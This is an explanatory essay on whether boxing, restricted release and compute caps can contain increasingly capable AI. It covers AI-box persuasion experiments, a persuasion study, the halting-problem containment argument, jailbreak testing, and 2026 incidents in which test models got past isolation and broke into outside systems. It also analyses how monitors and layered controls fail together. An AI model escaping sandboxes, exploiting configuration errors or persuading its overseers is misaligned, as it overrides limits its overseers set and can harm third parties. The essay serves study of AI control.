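# Whether limits on advanced AI can hold as systems become more capable

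## The three kinds of limit and what each assumes

Containing advanced AI means trying to keep a dangerous capability from doing harm or spreading by placing a limit around the system itself, on who may use it, or on what anyone may build. The harm might come from a system that pursues its own aims against its makers' wishes, or from a criminal who uses an obedient system to shut down a power grid. A containment argument consists of the claim that some limit will prevent such harm and the premises that claim needs. Much of the dispute is about how long those premises stay true. Optimists think a good limit can give people years to prepare. Sceptics think it gives them months at most, because both the systems and the methods of making them keep improving.

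### Training, weights and compute

The systems at issue are large neural networks, usually called models. A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question or a picture, into an output. A computer sets the weights during training. It feeds the network huge quantities of text and other data, compares the network's output with the desired output, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Running the trained model to get answers is called inference.

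Developers measure a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it took. A common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of data therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Inference takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, so the same model produces a thousand-token answer for some 2 × 10¹⁴, which is thirty billion times less. Training at this scale occupies a large data centre for weeks or months. The weights that come out of it, at two bytes each, take up 200 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive.

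Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it on a small fraction of the hardware used to train it. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models. Others guard theirs closely, especially those of frontier models, the most capable at a given time. Researchers also find better data, network designs and training procedures, so later teams can reach the same capability with less compute. Because of this algorithmic progress, a given number of training operations does not correspond to a fixed level of capability.

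### Three places to put a limit

Boxing isolates one system so that it can affect the world only through a few supervised channels. For example, a model might run on a computer with no network connection, in a locked room where an operator types in questions and reads the answers. In *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong (2013) examines a confined AI that can only answer questions, which he calls an oracle. He considers an oracle strictly safer than a general AI but still not particularly safe, because the people who read its answers can fall for a trick or come to depend on it.

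Restricted release is meant to prevent customers from misusing the system. It leaves the system connected and useful, but limits who gets it or what it will do for them. For example, a company might build a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, give the full version to the security staff of banks and water utilities, and sell the public a version that refuses to write attacks.

A capability cap is meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous system. For example, a treaty might ban training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Regulators would limit operations because a developer can calculate their number before training starts, when nobody can yet reliably predict the model's abilities.

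A cap requires far more people to cooperate than a box does. A single laboratory can box its own system without anyone else's agreement. It can also restrict its own release, but that achieves little once a competitor sells an equivalent system to anyone who wants it. A cap works only if nearly everyone able to train a model that would exceed it complies, whether willingly or not.

### What a system can do and what it wants

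In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how the builders of a machine far more intelligent than any human could keep it from harming people. He called this the control problem and divided the possible answers into two kinds, which Danaher (2014) restates in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*. Capability control limits what the system can do, so that it poses no threat whatever its motives. Motivation selection gives the system motives that are benevolent, or at least unthreatening.

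*Superintelligence 13*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, lists his methods of capability control, which include boxing, incentives to cooperate, "stunting" (limiting the system's faculties or its access to information) and tripwires that shut the system off when it crosses some boundary. Bostrom was thinking of a single project with a single machine. A capability cap is something like stunting extended by law to everyone. Restricted release fits less neatly into the division between capability control and motivation selection. Withholding a model from a user limits what that user can do with it, but training the model to refuse certain requests shapes the model's own dispositions, so it is partly motivation selection.

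Capability control is attractive because it doesn't require getting a system's motives right, which is hard. EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* lists four methods of motivation selection, including direct specification, which means writing the rules in by hand. Danaher illustrates how this can go wrong with Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. Because people come to harm all the time, a machine that followed this law literally and had enough power might put everyone into an artificial coma. Adding an exception for comas would leave every other odd reading of "harm" in place.

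Even so, Bostrom treated capability control as a short-term measure. *Superintelligence 20*, a later post from the same reading group, summarises him as saying that people will at some point want to select their machines' motivations. Part of his reason is that safety conflicts with usefulness. A box protects people by cutting off the machine's contact with the world, but a machine with no contact is useless, so its owners always have a reason to allow a little more. Stunting has the same problem, since too little leaves the system able to improve itself beyond its makers' control and too much leaves ordinary software. Timing is also difficult, because a simple machine may be unable to represent human values at all, while a superintelligent one may be able to resist having its values changed. The time a limit provides is therefore most useful if someone spends it working on the machine's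 motives before the machine can resist.

Not everyone accepts that the limit must fail. Brian Clegg, in a mostly favourable review that *Superintelligence 13* quotes, thought Bostrom had neglected the simple remedy of pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. That is a fair reply for one machine in one building, but a much weaker one for weights that somebody has copied to computers in several countries, since the operators would have to find all those computers first.

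Ernest Davis objected that shaping motives is easier than Bostrom supposed. In the review that *Superintelligence 20* quotes, he argues that a machine clever enough to manipulate people must already understand what they consider moral, and that once it does, there is no evident technical difficulty in getting it to comply. If Davis is right, a limit has to hold only briefly. But his example seems to count against him. A skilled manipulator understands his victims' morals very well and does not share them, so understanding morality does not by itself give a machine the motive to follow it.

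A temporary limit may still be valuable. *Option control*, a later essay that reworks Bostrom's distinction, argues that an agent's options depend on its environment as well as its capabilities, and that the two kinds of control support each other. When a system has poor options for seizing power, weaker inhibitions can be enough to stop it from trying, and the prospect of failure deters it more than when success is nearly assured. Its makers then need to give it decent motives, not perfect ones. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes a similar argument about restraint across the whole field: even limited or temporary success could make a significant difference. The essay also discusses the downsides, which include losing ground to authoritarian states and a backlog of progress reaching a society unprepared for it.

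### How growing capability strains a limit

Capability strains a limit from inside when the restricted system itself gets better at defeating it. A box that holds a mediocre programmer may not hold an excellent one. Capability strains a limit from outside when other people obtain the same capability more cheaply. Suppose a laboratory builds a box that never leaks, and a year later a rival trains an equally capable model for a tenth of the cost and connects it to the internet. The box has worked as designed, but the same capability is now available outside it. *Superintelligence 13* makes this point about capability control in general, arguing that the controlled AI falls behind an unconstrained one as soon as somebody else is less careful. The post also raises the possibility that this is too pessimistic, since a well-controlled AI might be nearly as useful as a free one, or might at least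 help its owners reach a more stable situation.

These strains call for different remedies. Stronger containment helps against the first but not the second. A compute cap, if it holds, slows the first because the contained systems grow less quickly, but algorithmic progress weakens the cap itself. If a capability takes ten times the permitted compute today, developers can reach it without exceeding the cap once methods have improved tenfold.

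AI systems have become much more capable in a short time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about three and a half minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what METR trusts its present tasks to measure. On ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that humans can solve in full, the best frontier model scored 0.5 percent when the test came out in March 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's standard set-up that September. Neither test measures how well a model can escape containment or help a criminal, but such rapid gains make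 it risky to assume that a barrier judged adequate will still be adequate six months later.

### Two meanings of containment

In computer security, and in much of the writing on superintelligence, "containment" means isolating a single system, also called boxing. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, uses the word for society's control over a whole technology. In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman and Bhaskar (2023) define it as "the ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". This would require interlocking technical, social and legal mechanisms, and isolating a single system would be one small part of them.

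Suleyman argues that "containment is not, on the face of it, possible," but that, for everyone's sake, it "must be possible."

The pessimistic half of Suleyman and Bhaskar's argument rests on history. Almost every foundational technology, from the plough to photography, has become cheaper and easier to use and has spread nearly everywhere. They expect competition between states, large profits and an open research culture to push AI the same way. The hopeful half rests on their fear of what happens if containment fails, and of the surveillance that a desperate attempt at it might bring. Those fears are a reason to attempt containment, but they aren't evidence that it will succeed. The historical half is better supported, but it doesn't show how long the spread will take, which is what matters most to somebody who wants a delay in which to fix vulnerable software or stock vaccines.

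Containment in one sense can succeed while containment in the other fails. A box may hold while society loses control of the technology, as in the case of the careless rival, or it may leak in a country whose laws on AI are otherwise working well. The claim that technologies always spread therefore doesn't show that a given box will fail, nor does a successful box show that a technology is under control. Suleyman (2025), in *From the Page*, the publisher's online excerpt from the book, adds that a technology's problems tend to grow with its power, so containment becomes more urgent over time. Given the strains described above, limits tend to become harder to keep as they become more necessary.

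### The assumptions

| Assumption | Limits that need it | How growing capability threatens it |
|---|---|---|
| The barrier is stronger than the system | Boxing | A better programmer or persuader finds more ways through the same barrier |
| The weights stay secret | Boxing, restricted release | More valuable weights attract more capable thieves |
| No equivalent exists elsewhere | Restricted release and caps; boxing too, if the aim goes beyond isolating one system | Rivals reach the same level at lower cost |
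| Danger needs large compute | Capability caps | Better methods bring dangerous models under the threshold |
| Those who hold the limit want to keep it | All three | The more useful a system is, the more its owners lose by holding it back |
| Violations are visible | All three | Smaller training runs and more skilful systems leave fewer traces |

A limit fails as soon as any one of its assumptions does. Restricted release depends on four assumptions. If each had a 90 percent chance of holding for the year, and the four were independent, the chance that all of them held would be 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. They are probably not independent, since one jump in capability can make the weights more tempting to steal and a rival's copy cheaper to build. If each assumption's individual odds stay the same, correlated failures make it more likely that all four hold, but also more likely that several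 fail together, which is a problem for anyone who relies on one limit to back up another.

Technical discussions of control can easily overlook whether people will be willing to keep a limit. A political scientist who commented on *Superintelligence 13* complained that the other participants often wrote "we" and "our", as though a single careful party would be building the machine. Politics always includes a "them", the commenter wrote, and usually many sides with incomplete information and partly conflicting values. Even within one country, several security agencies compete for funding and keep secrets from one another, and some will be less careful than others without intending to evade the controls.

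## Isolating a system from the world

The dispute over boxing is about whether a box can be both useful and secure once the system inside it is very capable.

### The case for a box and the case against it

Spelled out, the case for boxing runs as follows.

1. A system can harm people only by affecting something outside itself.
2. It can affect things outside itself only through channels, such as a network cable, a screen or a robot arm.
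3. Its builders can close every channel except a few that they choose.
4. The people who supervise those few channels can recognise harmful outputs and decline to act on them.
5. Therefore a boxed system does no harm, however capable it is and whatever it wants.

The first two premises are close to truisms. Philosophers have mostly accepted that builders can close the unwanted channels. They dispute that supervisors can cope with the channels that remain, an objection that depends on premises of its own.

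1. A box is worth having only if useful information comes out of it.
2. Useful information changes what people do.
3. The more capable a system is, the better it can choose its outputs to bring about one change rather than another.
4. The supervisors' ability to recognise a harmful output does not grow at the same rate.
5. Therefore, past some level of capability, no useful box is safe.

In his 2010 paper *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed developing advanced systems inside a simulated world and asked what would make that world leakproof. Nothing could come out of it, so nobody could observe it, because learning anything from the simulation would let information out. He concluded that a strictly leakproof version would be pointless. Chalmers also wanted to control what went in, since a system that has never been exposed to human language or psychology has little to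 work with if it tries to manipulate a human. Developers train today's models on enormous quantities of human writing, however, so a model has already processed a great deal of what people have published about persuasion, deception and computer security before anyone tries to isolate it.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes physical containment, which stops a system from acting on the world directly, from informational containment, which restricts what it can tell people. Engineers already know how to build some physical measures, such as a metal cage that blocks radio signals. He worries that informational containment could fail because a much more intelligent system might persuade the person at the terminal to loosen the restrictions.

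Much of the argument that supervisors fall behind rests on differences in thinking speed. In a 1993 essay, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine a prisoner whose masters think a million times more slowly than he does, so that a year for him is about half a minute for them. Vinge thought the prisoner would surely, over some years of his own time, come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set him free.

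### How much a channel can carry

A more capable system cannot necessarily do more with every channel. A system that may answer only yes or no, once, has two possible outputs. If its owners have decided beforehand what they will do in each case, and can accept either, no amount of intelligence lets the system bring about a third result. With n such answers there are 2ⁿ possible sequences, so twenty answers allow about a million. With effort, the owners could prepare for a million cases by sorting them into groups. Nobody could prepare for every possible free-text answer, because an answer of 1,000 tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible forms, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰.

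The output channel limits how much a system can gain from being more capable, and a one-bit channel limits it severely. Isolation can therefore still work for a small class of systems as they become more capable. For example, if a laboratory plans to test two vaccine candidates and asks the system which to test first, a hostile answer can at worst delay the better vaccine by one trial. But if the laboratory asks whether it can skip the trials, one bit is enough for a disaster. The danger depends on what people do with the answer, and people who have received many good answers will be tempted to skip a trial.

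Bloom and Multicore's *AI Boxing (Containment)* lists several other precautions from two 2012 papers, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking Inside the Box* and Roman Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the Singularity*. Erasing the machine's memory at intervals makes it harder for the machine to carry out a plan over many conversations. A virtual world between the machine and the real one might reveal hostile intentions early, if the machine believes the virtual world is real. Bostrom also suggested building several oracles with different code and different information, and showing people only the answers on which all of them agree. This helps if one oracle has a peculiar agenda, but much less if they all have the same reason to mislead.

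### Persuading the guard

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, tried to show by role-play that a human guard is a weak point. One person plays an AI in a box and another plays a gatekeeper who can release it. They talk by text, and the AI player wins if the gatekeeper agrees to release the AI. Yudkowsky played five games, against people who had approached him and who had to listen for at least two hours. Justin Corwin played 26, with no time limit, against people he had approached himself. Bloom and Multicore report that both men won many of their games but not all. Yudkowsky wrote in a 2008 essay that he had won his first three games and lost the last two. He has not published the transcripts.

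Three wins in five games are compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with any true success rate from about 15 to about 95 percent. Even that range assumes that the gatekeepers were a random sample, but they were volunteers. If the reports are honest, even one win shows that some people who intend to keep the AI confined will let it out after a long conversation with the human playing it. A system more persuasive than Yudkowsky should presumably do at least as well against the same people. But the games do not show how common such people are, or whether it would help to train gatekeepers or require two of them to agree. Without the transcripts, nobody else can find out which arguments worked. The stakes were also unreal, which could have made gatekeepers more willing to give in, because they lost nothing important by doing so, or less willing, because the person playing the AI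 could not really offer to cure anyone's disease.

Much better evidence on persuasion now exists, though it addresses a slightly different question. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first posted in June 2026, reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or human persuader, and rated the proposal again. Conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers compared the changes in opinion with those among people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

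| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, had done about eight hours of paid research, and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI and see what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

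In this study, experts competed against the AI to persuade members of the public. The study therefore does not show that an AI can talk a trained guard out of following instructions, and shifting someone's view on a policy question by a few points is very different from getting them to break a rule they have promised to keep. It does weaken the assumption that people can screen what a system tells them. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (r = 0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones.

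The most useful result for designing a box is that the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to human length and speed (0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6). Without these limits, it wrote replies of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limits also reduced the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. The advantage therefore seems to have come from the volume of information, which a narrow channel limits. This is encouraging for boxing, but the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion, and a later model might do more with fifty words than any debater can. The effects faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, but this offers little reassurance because a guard only has to stay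 persuaded long enough to open the door.

### What the halting problem rules out

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) goes beyond how likely a box is to fail and argues that containment is impossible in principle. A version appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021. The proof, which is short enough to give in full, rests on the theory of what computers can and cannot calculate.

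The argument starts from a result that Alan Turing proved in 1936. Suppose a procedure Halt(T, I) could tell, for every program T and input I, whether T eventually stops when run on I. One could then write a program called Contrary that takes the text of any program, uses Halt to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input, and does the opposite, running forever if the answer is yes and stopping if the answer is no. When Contrary is given its own text, it stops if Halt's answer is that it will run forever, and runs forever if Halt's answer is that it will stop. Halt is wrong either way, so no such procedure can exist.

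Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure Harm(R, D) that always finishes and returns TRUE exactly when running program R on input D harms people. They then define a two-step program, HaltHarm.

1. Run T on input I.
2. Run HarmHumans, a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.

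T runs in isolation, so the first step hurts nobody. HaltHarm therefore harms people if and only if it reaches the second step, and it reaches the second step if and only if T stops. In symbols,

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = TRUE ⇔ T halts on I.

Anyone with a perfect harm-checker could use it to solve the halting problem for every program and input. That is impossible, so a perfect harm-checker cannot exist.

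For example, suppose T searches the even numbers above 2, one by one, for a number that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Mathematicians have been trying since 1742 to prove the Goldbach conjecture, which implies that T will never stop. A perfect checker would have to settle the conjecture to determine whether the program "run T, then do harm" would ever do harm.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can simulate any other program, and that its programming language contains at least one harmful operation. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they are also true of an ordinary laptop connected to something dangerous. The proof does not depend on how intelligent the program is, and HaltHarm is two lines long. If the theorem showed that superintelligence cannot be contained,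 it would show the same of a spreadsheet that can run macros. It does not support the claim that boxes get weaker as systems get stronger, which the main objection to boxing relies on.

The authors recognize part of this difficulty. They observe that people run billions of programs on connected machines with no formal guarantee that any of them is safe, yet are confident enough for practical purposes. They reply only that it is not obvious whether the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They are right, but the reasons for doubt come from what such a system could do and do not depend on computability theory.

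Even if no method works for every program, it may still be possible to analyse a particular one, as an example from Alfonseca and colleagues shows. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no general method can identify busy beavers. They noted that even the five-state case was still open, with about forty machines that nobody had managed to analyse. In 2024 an online collaboration solved that case with a computer-checked proof, though the general problem remains undecidable. The example also supports their argument, because six-state machines are already far harder (the record-holder they cite writes more than 10¹⁸²⁶⁷ symbols) and an AI is a much larger program. But this is an argument about how difficult the analysis would be, which is a matter of degree, rather than a proof that it is impossible.

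They apply Rice's theorem too broadly, presenting it as showing that any non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable, including whether it is intelligent. The theorem concerns only properties of the function that a program computes. Whether a machine has more than ten states is a non-trivial property of the machine, but anyone can decide it by counting. The theorem also doesn't cover facts about a program's circumstances, such as whether the computer it runs on has a network card, which a technician can check.

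Isolating a system does not require predicting what it would do, just as a prison wall works without a forecast of what each inmate would do outside. The proof itself relies on isolation, since its first step is harmless only because T is cut off from the world. Complete isolation still fails the proof's definition of containment, because it blocks harmless actions as well as harmful ones, and the definition requires that harmless actions go ahead. The theorem therefore rules out a filter that stops all harmful actions and no harmless ones, but it does not rule out isolation.

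Real computers, unlike Turing's machines, have finite memory, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. A computer with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states, and if it has not stopped after that many steps, it must be repeating itself. In principle, one can therefore always find out whether a program will stop. In practice this is useless, because even a kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states. A time limit is more practical. If operators will shut a program down after an hour, they do not need to know whether it would do harm later.

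### What caution costs

A checker can err by passing a harmful program or by blocking a harmless one. The theorem shows that any checker that always gives an answer will sometimes err, but the designer can choose which kind of error it makes. A checker that passes only programs it can prove harmless will never pass a harmful one. Engineers routinely use such checkers. For example, the Linux operating system lets users load small programs into its most privileged part, but first runs a verifier that rejects any program it cannot show will finish and stay within its permitted memory. The verifier also rejects many harmless programs, which programmers then have to rewrite.

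Alfonseca and colleagues answer this with an argument that is better than their theorem. They say such methods work for restricted kinds of program, such as those used in train scheduling. But people want a superintelligence to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, and for that it would need a general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. No one can currently prove anything comparable about a network of a hundred billion weights, and no one has a formal definition of harm to use in such a proof. A cautious checker applied to frontier models themselves would block all of them, which would have the same effect as switching them off.

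Checking the outputs is more promising. If a mathematician asks the machine for a proof in a formal language, a small and well-understood program can verify every step, regardless of who or what wrote it. A cautious laboratory could even withhold the proof and show people only the verdict, which limits the machine's output to one bit. The same approach works for any problem whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. But there is no such quick check for a recommended drug or a plan for reforming a health service. For these, people must either run slow tests, which use up much of the time the machine saved, or trust the answer. Checking can therefore make an isolated system safe to use, but only for a rather small range of tasks, which depends on how many of the questions people care about have checkable answers.

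Even much looser forms of isolation already burden developers. When OpenAI tightened isolation in its research systems in the summer of 2026, staff had to review the affected workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume, and some needed further changes first. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages that OpenAI built for the models to use instead. According to the same article, Anthropic doubts that anyone can faithfully simulate complex web research offline and considers isolating the training infrastructure difficult and expensive.

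### The test incidents of 2026

Those changes followed a summer in which several isolated test environments failed to contain AI models. OpenAI states in its technical report that in July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, its models circumvented the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models under test reached the public internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations, according to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*.

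Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers regard the OpenAI case as the first real-world example of the loss of control researchers had long feared. He adds that the immediate consequences were limited, but that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. The case does not closely resemble the one philosophers had discussed, in which a captive wants its freedom and tries to persuade its guard to release it. OpenAI says that its models' actions were a by-product of trying to solve the test, and its account of how they got past the controls does not involve persuasion. Most writers had been willing to assume that builders can close every channel except the few they choose, and that assumption failed in this case.

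How strongly these failures count against boxing depends on whether each barrier was misconfigured, so that somebody left a way through a design that would have held, or outmatched, so that the system got past it even though everything was in place as designed. A manager at the security firm Forescout writes in TechRadar that models exploited vulnerabilities to defeat the isolation in some of the year's incidents. In others, according to the article, configuration errors had left routes to the internet open while the models had been told that they were in a simulation. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured. OpenAI's July incident looks much more like a case of an outmatched barrier, since the models circumvented controls that were in place.

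As models become more capable, they are more likely to find configuration mistakes that let them out of isolation. A defender of boxing can fairly call such mistakes ordinary lapses that checklists and inspections can fix. A model that uses an open connection because it was told that nothing around it is real hasn't defeated the isolation. But the distinction between a human lapse and a defeat by the model is less clear when only a capable model would have found the mistake. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that in September a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access by exploiting a configuration error. People made the error, but a weaker model might never have found it. Any large computer system contains small mistakes, most of which stay harmless because nobody finds them. If one mistake has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being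 found in any single run, the chance that at least one of 10,000 runs finds it is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Better models raise the chance per run, and longer training raises the number of runs. Configuration standards that were adequate for last year's models can therefore be inadequate for this year's, even if people are just as careful.

In the July test, OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could do, which makes the test's failure less surprising. Disabling safeguards is a sensible way to measure a dangerous ability, but it also meant that the test relied most heavily on isolation when the models were least likely to hold back.

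### Several layers instead of one

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described what the company calls defence in depth, with different safeguards for research, staff use and public release. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, and it did not claim that its own were impossible to breach. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the same document, similarly says that developers cannot rely on isolation as the only restraint.

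OpenAI still uses isolated environments and network barriers during research, and it has teams of its models try to break out of them. Monitors follow everything the frontier research models do, and if a model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work. A separate mechanism called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, and output also stops if Control Room itself becomes unavailable. This strict isolation largely ends once a model passes review for use by employees. The model then gets access to the internet and to company systems, and OpenAI relies more on the model's own dispositions and on monitoring, as IT之家 notes. Monitoring requires about 20 percent more computing during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

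One objection to boxing is that perhaps no single barrier is reliable against a very capable system. Adding layers addresses this better than strengthening one barrier, because a system that gets through one layer may still be caught by the next. If each of three layers fails 1 time in 10, and the failures are independent, all three would fail together 1 time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Everything in that calculation hangs on independence. The general formula is

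P(all three fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has) × P(third fails, given that both others have).

Suppose a system has a 1 in 10 chance of defeating the first layer of isolation. If it then has a 5 in 10 chance of defeating the second, and after that an 8 in 10 chance of defeating the third, its chance of defeating all three is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04, or 1 in 25. If any system that defeats one layer can defeat them all, the chance is still 1 in 10, and the second and third layers add expense but no protection.

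Even a small shared weakness greatly increases the chance that all the layers fail. If each layer still fails 1 time in 10, but a single cause brings down all three at once in 2 cases out of 100, then each layer fails with probability (0.10 − 0.02) / 0.98, or about 0.082, when that cause is absent. The chance that all three fail is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³, or about 1 in 49, which is about twenty times higher than for independent layers. Adding ten more layers with the same weakness would only lower it to about 1 in 50.

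Several layers can fail from the same cause. Two layers may run on the same software and share a flaw, or the same administrators may configure both and make the same mistake twice. If the monitor is a model from the same family as the model it watches, the two may have the same blind spots. A jump in capability can also weaken every layer at once, because the system gets better at finding flaws in all of them. Multiplying the layers' failure rates also treats failures as accidents, but a system that tries many routes towards its goal will tend to end up on one that has weak points in every layer. People can also switch a layer off on purpose, as OpenAI did in July, and it then gives no protection. The company says that the safeguards it uses in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe.

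OpenAI's own technical report accepts this point, listing among its lessons that security controls must be "robust and independent of one another", from prevention through detection to mitigation. Control Room, part of the new design, follows this advice. It works from within the infrastructure that runs the models, so a model can be stopped even if its research project failed to contain it or to build a working off-switch. This removes one cause that could make containment and shutdown fail together, but it would not help against a fault in the infrastructure that both depend on.

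Independence is also hard to demonstrate. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, an operator has to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, treats such cases as something to build towards, and acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous for AI as in those industries because new complexity appears at each level of capability. To be 95 percent confident that a set of layers fails together less than once in 1,000 attempts, a laboratory would need about 3,000 realistic escape attempts with no successes. Those tests would show only that the layers hold against the laboratory's existing models, so it would have to start counting again when it trained a better one.

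## Restricting who may use a model

A developer can connect a model to the outside world and still restrict who uses it. The strictest option is to keep the model for its own staff. The developer can also admit only vetted users, or sell the public a version that refuses certain requests. It can release the model in stages, starting with a few users or a weaker version and widening access if no serious misuse appears. A government can also suspend a model that is already on sale.

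OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator. It published the smallest version in February but held back the largest until November because it feared people would use it to generate fake news and spam. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

All of these restrictions depend on the weights staying secret and on no equally capable model being available elsewhere. Anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, note that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, could disable its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Vetting also requires the developer to know who its users are. A public version requires refusals that hold when people try to get around them, and a staged release requires misuse to be discovered before the next stage begins.

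### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not make it generally available. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The programmer Simon Willison thought the restriction justified in his post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, among them Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. These organisations could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own code before attackers had a comparable tool. By 2 June they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project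 Glasswing* (2026), and the company was admitting about 150 more organisations.

The vetting apparently failed on the day Mythos was announced. Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access that day and kept using the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity. In Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), Anthropic says it is investigating a claim of access through one of its outside vendors. A list of fifty approved organisations is therefore a poor guide to how many people can log in, since people could also get in through any contractor with a connection.

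The public waited nine weeks, until Anthropic released a single model under two names on 9 June (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity safeguards, and everyone else got Fable 5. Fable 5 runs with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

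Anthropic itself decided that these safeguards were good enough. Outside testers examined them, but the company chose the standard the safeguards had to meet. Only a week earlier, when it expanded Glasswing, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. The last tests may have taken place during that week.

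The testers looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak opens up a whole class of dangerous behaviour, whereas a narrow one gets a single kind of answer. Outsiders seeking rewards spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. If successes arrive at random, finding none in 1,000 hours is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true rate of up to three per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a thousand people who each tried for ten hours might find thirty. Most would be less skilled than the testers, which lowers the figure, but a model on general sale attracts far more than 10,000 hours of attempts. Anthropic thinks that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough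 that it can catch them first, and it keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days for this purpose.

Anthropic still restricts the version without safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) offers Fable 5.2 to everyone and Mythos 5.2 to organisations that apply and pass a check. The *Claude Mythos 5.2* page from mid-November, seven months after the first restriction, describes the same arrangement.

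### The June suspension

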